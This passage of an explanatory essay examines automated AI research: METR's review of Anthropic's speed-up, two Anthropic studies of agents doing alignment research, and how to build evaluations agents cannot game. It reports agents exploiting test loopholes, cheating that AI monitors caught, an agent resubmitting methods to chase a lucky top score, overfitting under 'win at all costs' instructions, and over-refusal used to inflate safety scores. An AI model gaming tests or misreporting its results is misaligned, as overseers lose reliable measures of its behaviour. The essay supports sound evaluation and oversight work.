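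Readers can't check this reply. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster. For now, people outside the two organizations can't inspect most of the method behind the main result, so they have to judge it by METR's reputation.

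Some of the doubts don't depend on hidden evidence. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, perhaps because it was catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's conclusion against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. A doubling remains a reasonable best guess. Ord's 1.4 is near the bottom of METR's overall range, which starts at 1.3, and below the confidence interval for the benchmark scores, which starts at 1.5.

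### Does faster progress count against the argument?

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress over the next 12 months, which seems to count against the view that human checking is the limit. But METR was not confident in this finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. Infobae lists bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, but not in human checking.

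A doubling of progress rules out the most extreme version of the argument, in which human checking made up more than half of the old process and people kept doing all of it at the old speed. But if checking made up 20 percent, progress could speed up as much as fivefold, so a bottleneck of that size might not show yet.

A more basic difficulty is that benchmark scores rise whether or not anyone has checked the work behind them. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, which are close to the Safe Industrial Zone, where it is practical for people to check the work and a program can often do it for them. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The ideas that stick are the ones that score well on the test, so nobody has to read all ten attempts. This is hill-climbing, so some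 of the winners will score well by luck, as the best of the 100 spam filters did.

Someone who trains models could reasonably answer that this doesn't matter much. If a new model is better at writing code, customers benefit even if nobody knows which of last month's changes were responsible. A company that retests the finished model on fresh tasks will also discard most of the gains that were due to luck. Catalini and colleagues would reply that the trouble lies in whatever the tests don't cover, such as a hidden security flaw or a model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test. Scores could double under either view, so METR's main finding doesn't show which is right. Settling the question would require a record of how much of the work people had checked, and of how many errors later came to light in the checked and unchecked parts.

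The assessment itself shows checking falling behind. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at the point where its research was moving fast enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report in August, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private data, which is below the threshold by much less than the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published that judgment on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. By then Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models, and it has since said in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed the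 threshold.

Developers did not wait for the check. This fits the prediction that companies will go ahead with unverified work better than the prediction that people will spend their days verifying it.

### What if AI does the checking too?

Human work shifts toward checking only if checking speeds up less than the rest of the work. AI can speed up checking too, for example by condensing a long transcript into the few steps a person needs to look at. If such tools cut the eight hours of checking in the 40-hour project to four, the agents' part would still take 2 hours and 40 minutes, so checking would fall only from 75 percent of the project to 60 percent. If checking also became 12 times as fast, it would go back to 20 percent, and researchers would spend no more of their week on it than they did before agents.

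A company can also have one AI system check another, with no person involved. Catalini and colleagues include this option in their model, where the cost of checking becomes the lower of the human cost and the AI cost. The AI cost falls toward zero as computing power grows, so in theory the measurability gap closes.

Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI only appears to close the gap, because the agent and the checker are likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong. A checker with unrelated weaknesses that misses one error in ten lets 10 wrong results through. A checker trained on data similar to the agents' might accept many of the same mistakes and miss 60. In both cases, the company can truthfully report that it has checked every result. Catalini and colleagues represent this problem as a penalty that makes AI systems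 drift from what people want much faster when AI does the checking. They assume the penalty is large and don't measure it.

Shared blind spots are a good reason to distrust the AI checker, but people wouldn't necessarily do better. A careful person with time for only 50 of the 1,000 results would see about five errors and might catch four or five. About 95 would get through, compared with 60 for the flawed AI checker. Some automatic checkers also work differently from the agent. A program that verifies mathematical proofs applies fixed rules to each step, so a wrong step can't pass by seeming persuasive. A person still has to check that the program verified the intended theorem.

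The way Catalini and colleagues define human work also makes their conclusion hard to refute. Once a check becomes automatic, like a test that code either passes or fails, they count it as execution rather than verification. Human verification is then whatever machines can't yet measure, so it can't disappear until machines can measure everything, though it could shrink to an hour a week.

The AI checker in the example shows how people could be indispensable as checkers and still spend little of their time checking. It accepts 960 results, of which 60 are wrong, or about one in 16. A person who reads 100 of the accepted results at random will find around six errors and learn roughly how often the checker fails. At half an hour each, this takes 50 hours. It would take just as long if the agents had produced a million results, because the precision of the estimate depends on the sample size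 and hardly at all on the total number of results.

Sampling works much less well for rare errors. If one result in 10,000 contains a disastrous error, a person would have to read about 30,000 results to have a 95 percent chance of coming across one. At half an hour each, that would take 15,000 hours. Sampling also fails when the reader makes the same mistakes as the AI, as can happen on hard-to-supervise tasks.

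## What happened when AI agents were given whole research problems?

Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers, from April and August 2026, dealt with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Both used problems whose solutions could be graded by their results, so they show how much work was left for people in the setting that suits agents best.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

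People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than they are, and some of their labels will be wrong. In April, Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak model replaces the people. It compares pairs of chatbot answers and labels the one it rates as better, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The research problem is to find a training method that makes the student better than its teacher.

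The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student has a PGR of 0 at 60 percent accuracy, 0.5 at 70 percent, and 1 at 80 percent.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. With the accuracies in the example, these results correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 percent.

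The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing power for training. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study. The two efforts therefore cost roughly the same, but the researchers were tuning known methods to set a baseline, while the agents could invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test set "essentially" a validation set, which is data for choosing between versions rather than measuring final performance. Some of the 0.97 may therefore be luck, as with the best of the 100 spam filters.

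Results on new data are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new kinds of data, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on computer code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

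### The failed trial on a production model

All these results came from small models that anyone can download. Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains its commercial models. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this failure its main point and reported that the winning method's effect had vanished.

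The method tested on Anthropic's production data may not have been the agents' best one. Anthropic's summary calls it their most effective, but the full report by Wen and colleagues describes a method that had scored 0.78, not 0.97. This method prompts the strong model to choose which of two answers it prefers, uses the choices to estimate where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, and corrects the doubtful labels. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that their prompt was too simple, because the model had to pick A or B without reasoning first.

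The only trial at scale tested one method, and it failed. That is weak evidence that agents' discoveries don't work at scale, but the paper's explanation for the failure applies to more than this case. The paper reports that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with, so a method fails wherever those features are missing.

### What the agents needed from people

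Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. A second team without these suggestions soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although it still scored almost three times the human baseline. Agents also did worse with more detailed guidance, whether they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

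Wen and colleagues see evaluation design as the new bottleneck because agents can easily try many ideas, which can make up for a lack of research taste. Agents succeeded in several directions that the authors had expected to fail and that a researcher with limited time would probably have skipped. When agents can try almost everything, which ideas survive depends on the score, so any flaw in the score affects the result. The authors tried hard to make their tests resistant to cheating but predicted none of the shortcuts the agents found.

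They also reported spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with such methods themselves. Checking was a large part of the work left to people, but it was quick, which fits less well with a future in which it fills the researcher's week. They expect checking to become harder if agents optimize only for the score and the agents' ideas become difficult to follow.

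### Repairing ten kinds of bad behaviour

In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents ten problems, each a known way for an AI model to misbehave. In deception, for example, a model under pressure states something that contradicts its own answer to a neutral question. In sycophancy, it gives in to a user's mistaken belief. In a jailbreak, it complies with a disguised harmful request, and in a prompt injection, it follows an instruction hidden in a document.

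A team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents trained small models, so each attempt took only about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and most teams made 150 to 220 attempts. Agents could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined these shares into a score using a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90 percent of the gap on one scores 60 percent if it closes 40 percent on the other, and zero if it closes none. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

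Chen and colleagues also had experienced researchers propose methods for seven of the ten problems:

| Problem | Human ideas tested | Best human idea | Agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |
| Deception | 6 | 51% | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2% | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |
| Privacy violation | none | – | 57% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 0% | 41% |
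| Hallucination | none | – | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | none | – | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |

The agents' gains extended beyond the benchmarks they had practised on. For each problem, Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The final test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to try to provoke another into misbehaving. The trained models did better on almost every problem. This was the cleanest test, because nobody had used its results to choose a method.

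The Petri results also give a reason to doubt the highest scores. Petri's judge rates behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower ratings being safer. On deception, the untrained model got 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking got 5.4, and the winner got 5.7. On prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Moving from a mid-ranked method to the winner therefore raised the benchmark score but made little or no difference to how the model behaved in new situations. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods on each of two problems.

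The repairs also lowered the models' measured ability to follow detailed instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of these methods failed the check on general abilities, because with 200 to 300 questions per test it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### Working directly on a production-grade model

Agents that can work directly on a large model don't have to transfer a method from a small one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a somewhat more capable model to work on, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

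The winning set contained about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the agent was optimizing its score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65 percent. The audit also covered only ten problems, whereas Anthropic's normal training must address many others. The result is still more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, because it shows an agent improving a large commercial model, at least on the behaviour it could measure.

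### Why the contest with researchers was uneven

The 28 researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten problems. They chose the problem they were most confident about and had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method. They could use AI to find papers and help with the writing, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal before Chen and colleagues implemented it.

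The size of the agents' lead on deception depends on which results are compared. Anthropic's chart shows 85 percent for agents and 20 percent for people, but the first figure is for the agents' best method, averaged over several runs, and the second is the average of six human ideas. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. This matches a comparison of 82 percent with 68 percent, but the human idea that scored 68 percent failed the check on general abilities. The best human idea that passed scored 51 percent.

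None of these comparisons puts people and agents on equal terms, because the researchers couldn't test their ideas. After each attempt, an agent learned how much it had gained on every benchmark and could fix whichever one was limiting its score. A researcher had to get all the benchmarks right without seeing a result, and scored zero if even one was wrong. This may explain some of the zeros in the table. The agents needed 14.5 hours of trial and feedback on jailbreaks, and 9.7 hours on deception, to beat an idea that a person had written down without running it. This suggests that the agents' advantage came more from repeated attempts than from better first ideas.

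The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck could have inflated it. The benchmarks have about 200 questions each, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, or 7 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Averaging over four benchmarks halves that to 3.5 percent. As a rough estimate, if all 150 methods were equally good, the best would score about 2.6 standard errors, or 9 points, too high. Luck of that size could account for much of the agents' 14-point lead on sycophancy, but not for their 77-point lead on prompt injection.

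Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison. A fair comparison would let the researchers run experiments and would score both sides on tests that neither had practised on.

Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 at $4 an hour each, before the cost of the graphics processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. At those prices, a laboratory could get more for its money from two days of trial and error by five agents than from one day of a researcher's thought, even if the agents' ideas are no better.

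### Did it help to start from a researcher's idea?

Chen and colleagues also used the 30 human ideas as starting points. In 30 new runs, the agents had to implement one researcher's idea faithfully before changing it, and could abandon it only after a fair trial. In another 30 runs on the same problems, the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs had similar final scores.

Giving each agent in a team a different human idea didn't help either. On jailbreaks, these teams started with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts as the agents settled on one family of methods.

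The agents without a researcher's proposal still had plenty of human ideas to draw on, so these results don't show that human ideas are worthless. Before each run, other agents surveyed the published research, and the teams relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. A researcher who knows the same papers as the agents may have little to add on a well-studied problem. Human ideas could be worth much more on a problem with few published papers, but the experiment didn't include such a problem.

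Many of the proposals were also poor starting points. On three of the seven problems, every human idea had scored zero. The researchers gave their advice only once, so the experiment didn't test whether someone could have improved a run by following it and redirecting the agents.

Neither study found that agents benefited from a detailed plan supplied in advance. The April study's agents did much better when given different starting directions, but those directions were a few vague words, and they helped by keeping nine agents from all doing the same thing. That comparison also involved only one team of each kind.

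### The work that people did

The human contribution was similar in the two studies, except that AI models did more of the checking in August:

| Job | April: weak teacher | August: ten kinds of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People picked a problem with a single objective score | People picked ten problems that public benchmarks already measured |
| Building and validating the tests | People assembled three datasets and removed patterns that gave away the answers | People inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each candidate benchmark |
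| Dealing with loopholes | People patched the tests after agents had exploited them, and disqualified the entries | People set the rules in advance, and AI monitors screened the code before training and the transcripts afterwards |
| Reading the methods | People studied the methods and chose which to try on new data | Agents wrote a short paper on each method before training, so that people could follow it |

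To validate the tests, people inspected 50 items from each benchmark. The August study drew on more than two dozen published benchmarks, so they inspected well over a thousand items, not counting those from benchmarks they rejected. Reading all 1,601 methods the agents proposed would have been even more work. Chen and colleagues had Claude models approve the code, grade the complexity of the methods and look for cheating, which the models confirmed in 2.4 percent of cases.

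The agents' results depended heavily on the choice of tests. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed the gap by 2 percent on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other. The agents were as capable as before, but working with the narrower test led them to a method that did not help on the other two.

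### How far the results carry over

Anthropic describes the April problem as unusually well suited to automation and says the result does not make AI models general-purpose alignment scientists. The August study has a similar limit. Its later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), drops the word "reliably" from the title and restricts the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

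Gains can be much smaller, even on problems with a score. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested four agents on 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, the model used in the April study, improved on the published results by 10.4 percent on average. Most of that came from three benchmarks, with gains of 64.4, 46.4 and 14.7 percent, while the other 17 averaged about 5 percent. These gains are useful but fall far short of closing nearly the whole gap.

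Many important alignment tasks are hard to supervise. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) treat the April study as an early stage of automation, in which agents raise a metric and people judge what the gain means. People still have to decide, for instance, whether a method that works on two small models would also work on a system more capable than its overseers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that no one can safely deploy a dangerous system to find out, so errors of judgment may go uncorrected.

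*Alignment is not solved*, an essay on automating this research, is more optimistic. It argues that researchers have already made many parts of alignment measurable, with PGR as one example, and could do the same for others by writing a scoring guide, letting agents optimize against it, and refining it until it is hard to cheat. The two Anthropic studies give this view some support, because problems that once needed a researcher's judgment now have usable scores. But those scores depended heavily on refining, and humans did most of that work in both studies.

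The time each attempt takes also limits the approach. The August agents could make 150 attempts because each took only half an hour to train, so five processors could finish them all in 15 hours. If each attempt took a day, the same search would last a month. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only after an agent has been working for days, and worry that alignment research will advance more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback comes sooner.

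Evidence on open-ended research is thin. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* describes a study, published on August 18 by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and co-authors, in which agents failed to carry out open-ended research on their own. They gave up promising leads too early and ignored outside feedback. The study covered only two agent-written papers, and Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledge that its design was partly subjective.

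## How do you build an evaluation that an AI researcher cannot win by cheating?

A good evaluation makes real improvement the easiest way to raise the score. No test achieves this completely, but designers can block many other ways to raise it before an agent starts work. The best-documented example is the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which agents trained small models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour.

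### Choosing the tests

Agents can learn the quirks of a single test instead of fixing the behaviour behind it, as the prompt-injection team with only one benchmark showed. Chen and colleagues found the same with jailbreaks when they gave three teams of agents one benchmark each. The median agent's best method closed 24 percent of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark, 69 percent on another and 79 percent on the third. On benchmarks a team had not practised on, its winning method changed the average score by at most 3 points.

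In the main study, agents therefore had to improve their scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The benchmarks had to differ in subject, scoring, how their authors produced the data, or the form of the interaction, such as a single question or a long conversation. These differences matter more than the number of benchmarks, because five tests built from the same templates would share the same quirks.

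To be accepted, a benchmark had to run within about half an hour and pass a manual check. People read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that the answer key was right and that the bad answers showed the behaviour in question, not confusion about the instructions. This check catches large faults but can miss smaller ones. If 11 percent of an answer key were wrong, a reader of 25 questions would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no errors. An agent with 150 attempts might well exploit a flaw of that size.

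The model also needed room to improve. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5 and 90 percent on it. A model that starts at 95 percent on 200 questions can get only ten more right. If it starts near zero, it may lack the ability the test requires, and better behaviour wouldn't raise its score. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 separately graded examples, with variations on one scenario counted as a single example. A set of 500 questions made by swapping names in 20 stories would count as 20 examples, too few to qualify.

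The hidden benchmark, which agents never saw, had to test the same cause of bad behaviour in new circumstances. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction have different causes, and a method that fixes one may not fix the other, so it would be unfair to judge a method for the first by a hidden test of the second. For some behaviours, the circumstances changed only slightly. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had practised on. The hidden test for prompt injection moved the model to a different setting, where it had to use tools, so success on it is stronger evidence that a method generalizes.

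### Turning several tests into one score

Chen and colleagues call the share of the gap that a method closes on a benchmark its closed fraction:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 50 to 80 percent has a closed fraction of 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. If a model gets worse, its closed fraction is negative.

An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method scores 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on the third. The ordinary average is 0.4, but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing well on the others.

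The geometric mean also encourages work on the weakest benchmark. With fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 0.33. Raising the weakest fraction from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the score to 0.42, while raising one of the others from 0.6 to 0.7 increases it only to 0.35. An ordinary average would increase by the same amount in both cases.

This rule is too harsh when some tests leave little room for improvement. In a separate experiment on larger models, Chen and colleagues scored ten behaviours together, and the untrained models were already close to safe on most of them. Under the rule, a single behaviour that didn't improve would have made the whole score zero. So they took the geometric mean of the scores for only the behaviours that improved, and multiplied it by the share of the ten that improved.

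Under the new rule, a small improvement on one more behaviour can lower a method's score. If a method closes half the gap on nine behaviours and leaves the tenth unchanged, it scores 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. If it also closes 1 percent of the gap on the tenth, the score falls to 0.34, because that 1 percent now enters the geometric mean. An agent would do better to leave the tenth behaviour alone unless it could close at least 17 percent of the gap. Agents don't seem to have exploited this, since nine of the ten best accepted submissions in one run improved all ten behaviours. But designers can find such flaws before an agent does by trying the rule on a few invented numbers.

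### Keeping the answers out of reach

In the April study by Wen and colleagues, agents submitted predictions for each test question, which let them work out hidden answers from changes in the score. In August, agents had to submit a trained model instead. A separate program loaded the model, ran it on the questions and returned only totals. The hidden data belonged to a different user account, and the operating system blocked the agents' account from reading it, so secrecy didn't depend on agents obeying an instruction not to look.

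However, file permissions can't protect a test that is already on the internet. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were practising on, as a human researcher would, and most of these benchmarks are public. Chen and colleagues scored the models on a private subset of the questions and had a monitor read each method's code for any use of benchmark data. These precautions help, but they can't rule out that the model behind the agents had seen the same questions during its training.

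The system also locked the short paper that agents wrote on each method before training, so they could not rewrite it to fit the result. An agent that changed its code after approval had to get the code approved again.

### What a high score can hide

Training that fixes one behaviour can damage a model in other ways, so the August study included a check that every method had to pass, whatever its score. The check used 300 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts for which a program could verify that the model had followed instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on any of these three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

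Each interval extends about 6 points either side of the score, and a method fails only if the two intervals do not overlap, so the gate misses drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning method for reward hacking lowered its model's mathematics score by 10 points and still passed.

A different calculation could catch such drops without more questions. Both models answer the same questions, so a designer can look only at those that exactly one model got right. Suppose the trained model gets 25 questions wrong that the untrained model got right, and 5 right that the untrained model got wrong. On 200 questions this is a drop of 10 percentage points, which the gate would probably accept. But if training had made no real difference, a split at least this unfavourable among those 30 questions would occur only about once in 6,000 cases.

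An evaluation needs to protect helpfulness as well as general ability, because the easiest way to make a model look safe is to train it to refuse requests, including harmless ones. In the jailbreak experiment with single benchmarks, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too much. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80 percent of the gap, compared with 29 percent for the accepted ones. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests, far below the required 58 percent.

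The same thing happened when agents worked on all ten behaviours for a week. On the smaller of the two models, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 out of 100 but failed the refusal gate, and the best accepted one scored 22. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed because of refusals. Without that gate, the study would have reported a much higher score for a less useful model. The best accepted submission only just passed, so random variation may have decided whether it did. When agents optimize against a limit, designers should expect the best entries to end up close to it.

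### The luck of the best attempt

As with the 100 spam filters, the best of many equally good attempts will beat the average through luck alone, even if the agent follows every rule. The table gives its expected lead, for models that answer about half the questions correctly:

| Number of attempts | Lead in standard deviations | Lead on a 200-question test | Lead on a 5,000-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
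| 10 | 1.5 | 5.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 11.5 points | 2.3 points |

The lead grows slowly with the number of attempts and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so lengthening the test protects much better than limiting attempts. These figures assume that each attempt's luck is independent, but similar attempts tend to get the same questions right, which makes the lead smaller.

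Selection is still useful when attempts differ in quality. If quality varies as much as luck does, about half of the winner's lead is real. The winning method is probably a good one, but we should expect it to score lower the next time it is tested. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that repeatedly revise themselves.

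One remedy is to retrain the winning method with fresh random seeds and report the average of the new runs, excluding the winning run. Telling agents this in advance also gives them less reason to resubmit the same method in the hope of a lucky score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the research group Arcadia Impact, describes an agent that resubmitted a method for this reason. When asked about its goal, the agent said that only its maximum score counted and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

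Rerunning a method with fresh seeds removes the luck of a particular training run, but a method that happens to suit 200 particular questions will suit them again. The final score therefore has to come from new questions, and these must not be used to choose the winner. If a researcher tests the five leading methods on a hidden set of 200 questions and reports the best result, luck can add about 4 points.

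Chen and colleagues therefore used three levels of testing. They ranked the methods on the practice benchmarks, used the hidden benchmark to choose one of the leaders, and then tested the chosen method with Petri, which had played no part in the selection. Petri remains an independent test only as long as the researchers accept its result. If they dislike the result, change the method and run Petri again, they are using it as another practice test.

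### Every score gives something away

An agent can learn about a hidden test from its scores alone. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulates an extreme case with predictors that guess at random. Suppose an agent submits 100 sets of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that scored above 50 percent, and submits their majority vote. Each set it kept is right slightly more often than wrong on these questions, and the vote combines those small advantages. The combined answers will score about 57 percent on the test, compared with about 54 percent for the best single set, but they will score 50 percent on new questions.

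Whenever an agent uses past scores to decide what to try next, its methods begin to depend on the particular questions in the test, even if nobody intends this. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives an example from the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest. By 2024, its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, limits the problem by showing entrants their score on one part of the test data and keeping their score on the rest secret until the competition ends.

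Limiting the number of submissions helped little in the April study. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed cheating only at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways. Part of the reason may be that going from 1,000 attempts to 100 removes only about a fifth of the luck, as shown in the table above. A cap of ten would also rule out the search that made agents useful in August, when most teams made at least 150 attempts.

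Designers can instead reveal less about the test with each submission. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tell the agent only whether its new version has replaced the old one. They also demand stronger evidence as the run goes on, because even these decisions reveal a little about the test. In their experiment, an AI model spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies land by its forest cover. All the changes accepted under their rules were real improvements, while up to 20.7 percent of those accepted under competing rules were not.

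The final programs were about equally good, with the new rule finishing within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. False acceptances did little harm to the final program, so a company that only wants a better program could tolerate them. They would be unacceptable to a researcher who wants to know which changes work, because up to a fifth of the reported discoveries would be false.

This guarantee requires a large test. Suppose the agent offers eight versions per round, each version differs from the current one on a tenth of the questions, and the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of any false acceptance in the whole run. By Sun and colleagues' formula, a 10,000-question test can detect an improvement of about 1.2 points in the first round. By round 100, after ten accepted changes, the smallest improvement it can detect is about 3.8 points. With 200 questions, the versions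 would differ on only 20, and by round 100 even a version that did better on all 20 would not pass. The benchmarks in the August study had about 200 questions each, so they would have been too small to provide this guarantee.

Leakage may matter less in ordinary research than the theory suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents normal numerical scores on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds. Performance on hidden data kept pace with the scores on all eight. Agents that learned only whether they had beaten their previous best did at least as well as agents that saw the full score. The agents apparently needed to know little more than which broad approaches worked.

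These results are compatible with the trouble Wen and colleagues had. Bertran and colleagues' test sets had at least 5,000 examples, so luck had little effect on the scores, and their instructions didn't push agents to win at any cost. When the researchers gave agents direct access to the test data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the agents overfitted badly. Of 102 versions that set a new best score, 38 did more than 10 percent better on the visible test than on hidden data.

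In the same experiment, Bertran and colleagues also found a useful check for overfitting. They had an AI model summarize each version's strategy in at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and a fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data. The agent fell short of the original score on all 38 overfitted versions but on only 6 of the other 64. A summary that short can usually describe a sound method, but it can't hold the hundreds of particular test answers that give an overfitted version its advantage.

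### Why tests wear out

A test that works today will become less useful even if nobody cheats. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model:

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Bias is a consistent error, such as the boost a model gets from having seen the questions in training. Noise is random error, and it grows as the test's validity falls. Validity is the sum of what each question contributes. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do, because questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong don't show which models are better. It contributes less as it becomes more exposed, meaning that models or their developers have learned what to expect.

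Suppose a test has 100 equally useful questions and a validity of 1, and random error typically shifts a score by 1 point. A year later, 60 of the questions are trivial for the best models, and exposure has halved the value of the other 40. Validity has fallen to 0.2, so random error is now about 5 points. A 4-point lead used to distinguish two models clearly, but it is now weak evidence of which is better.

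To keep a test useful, people have to replace its questions at least as fast as the old ones lose their value. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a new question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because fewer experts can write the harder ones. They also expect companies to spend too little on new questions, since most of the benefit goes to others. They advise keeping the current questions secret and publishing how the test is built, who wrote it and how its owners check for leaks.

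The model shows why a test needs upkeep, but it can't be used to predict how long one will last, because Esposito and Zhang chose its formulas for simplicity and did not fit them to benchmark results. Their main result also assumes that bias stays fixed as validity falls, although leaked questions tend to increase bias too. Bias is a harder problem than noise for automated research, because adding more questions of the same kind averages out noise but does not reduce bias. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that leading AI models exploit known test cases even when nobody has prompted them to cheat.

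Questions on human exams also become less useful with repeated use, so designers of computerized exams control how often each one appears. An automated researcher can overuse a question much faster than students do. In the August study, a team of agents could test more than 150 models on the same 200 questions in two days.

### Can agents build the tests too?

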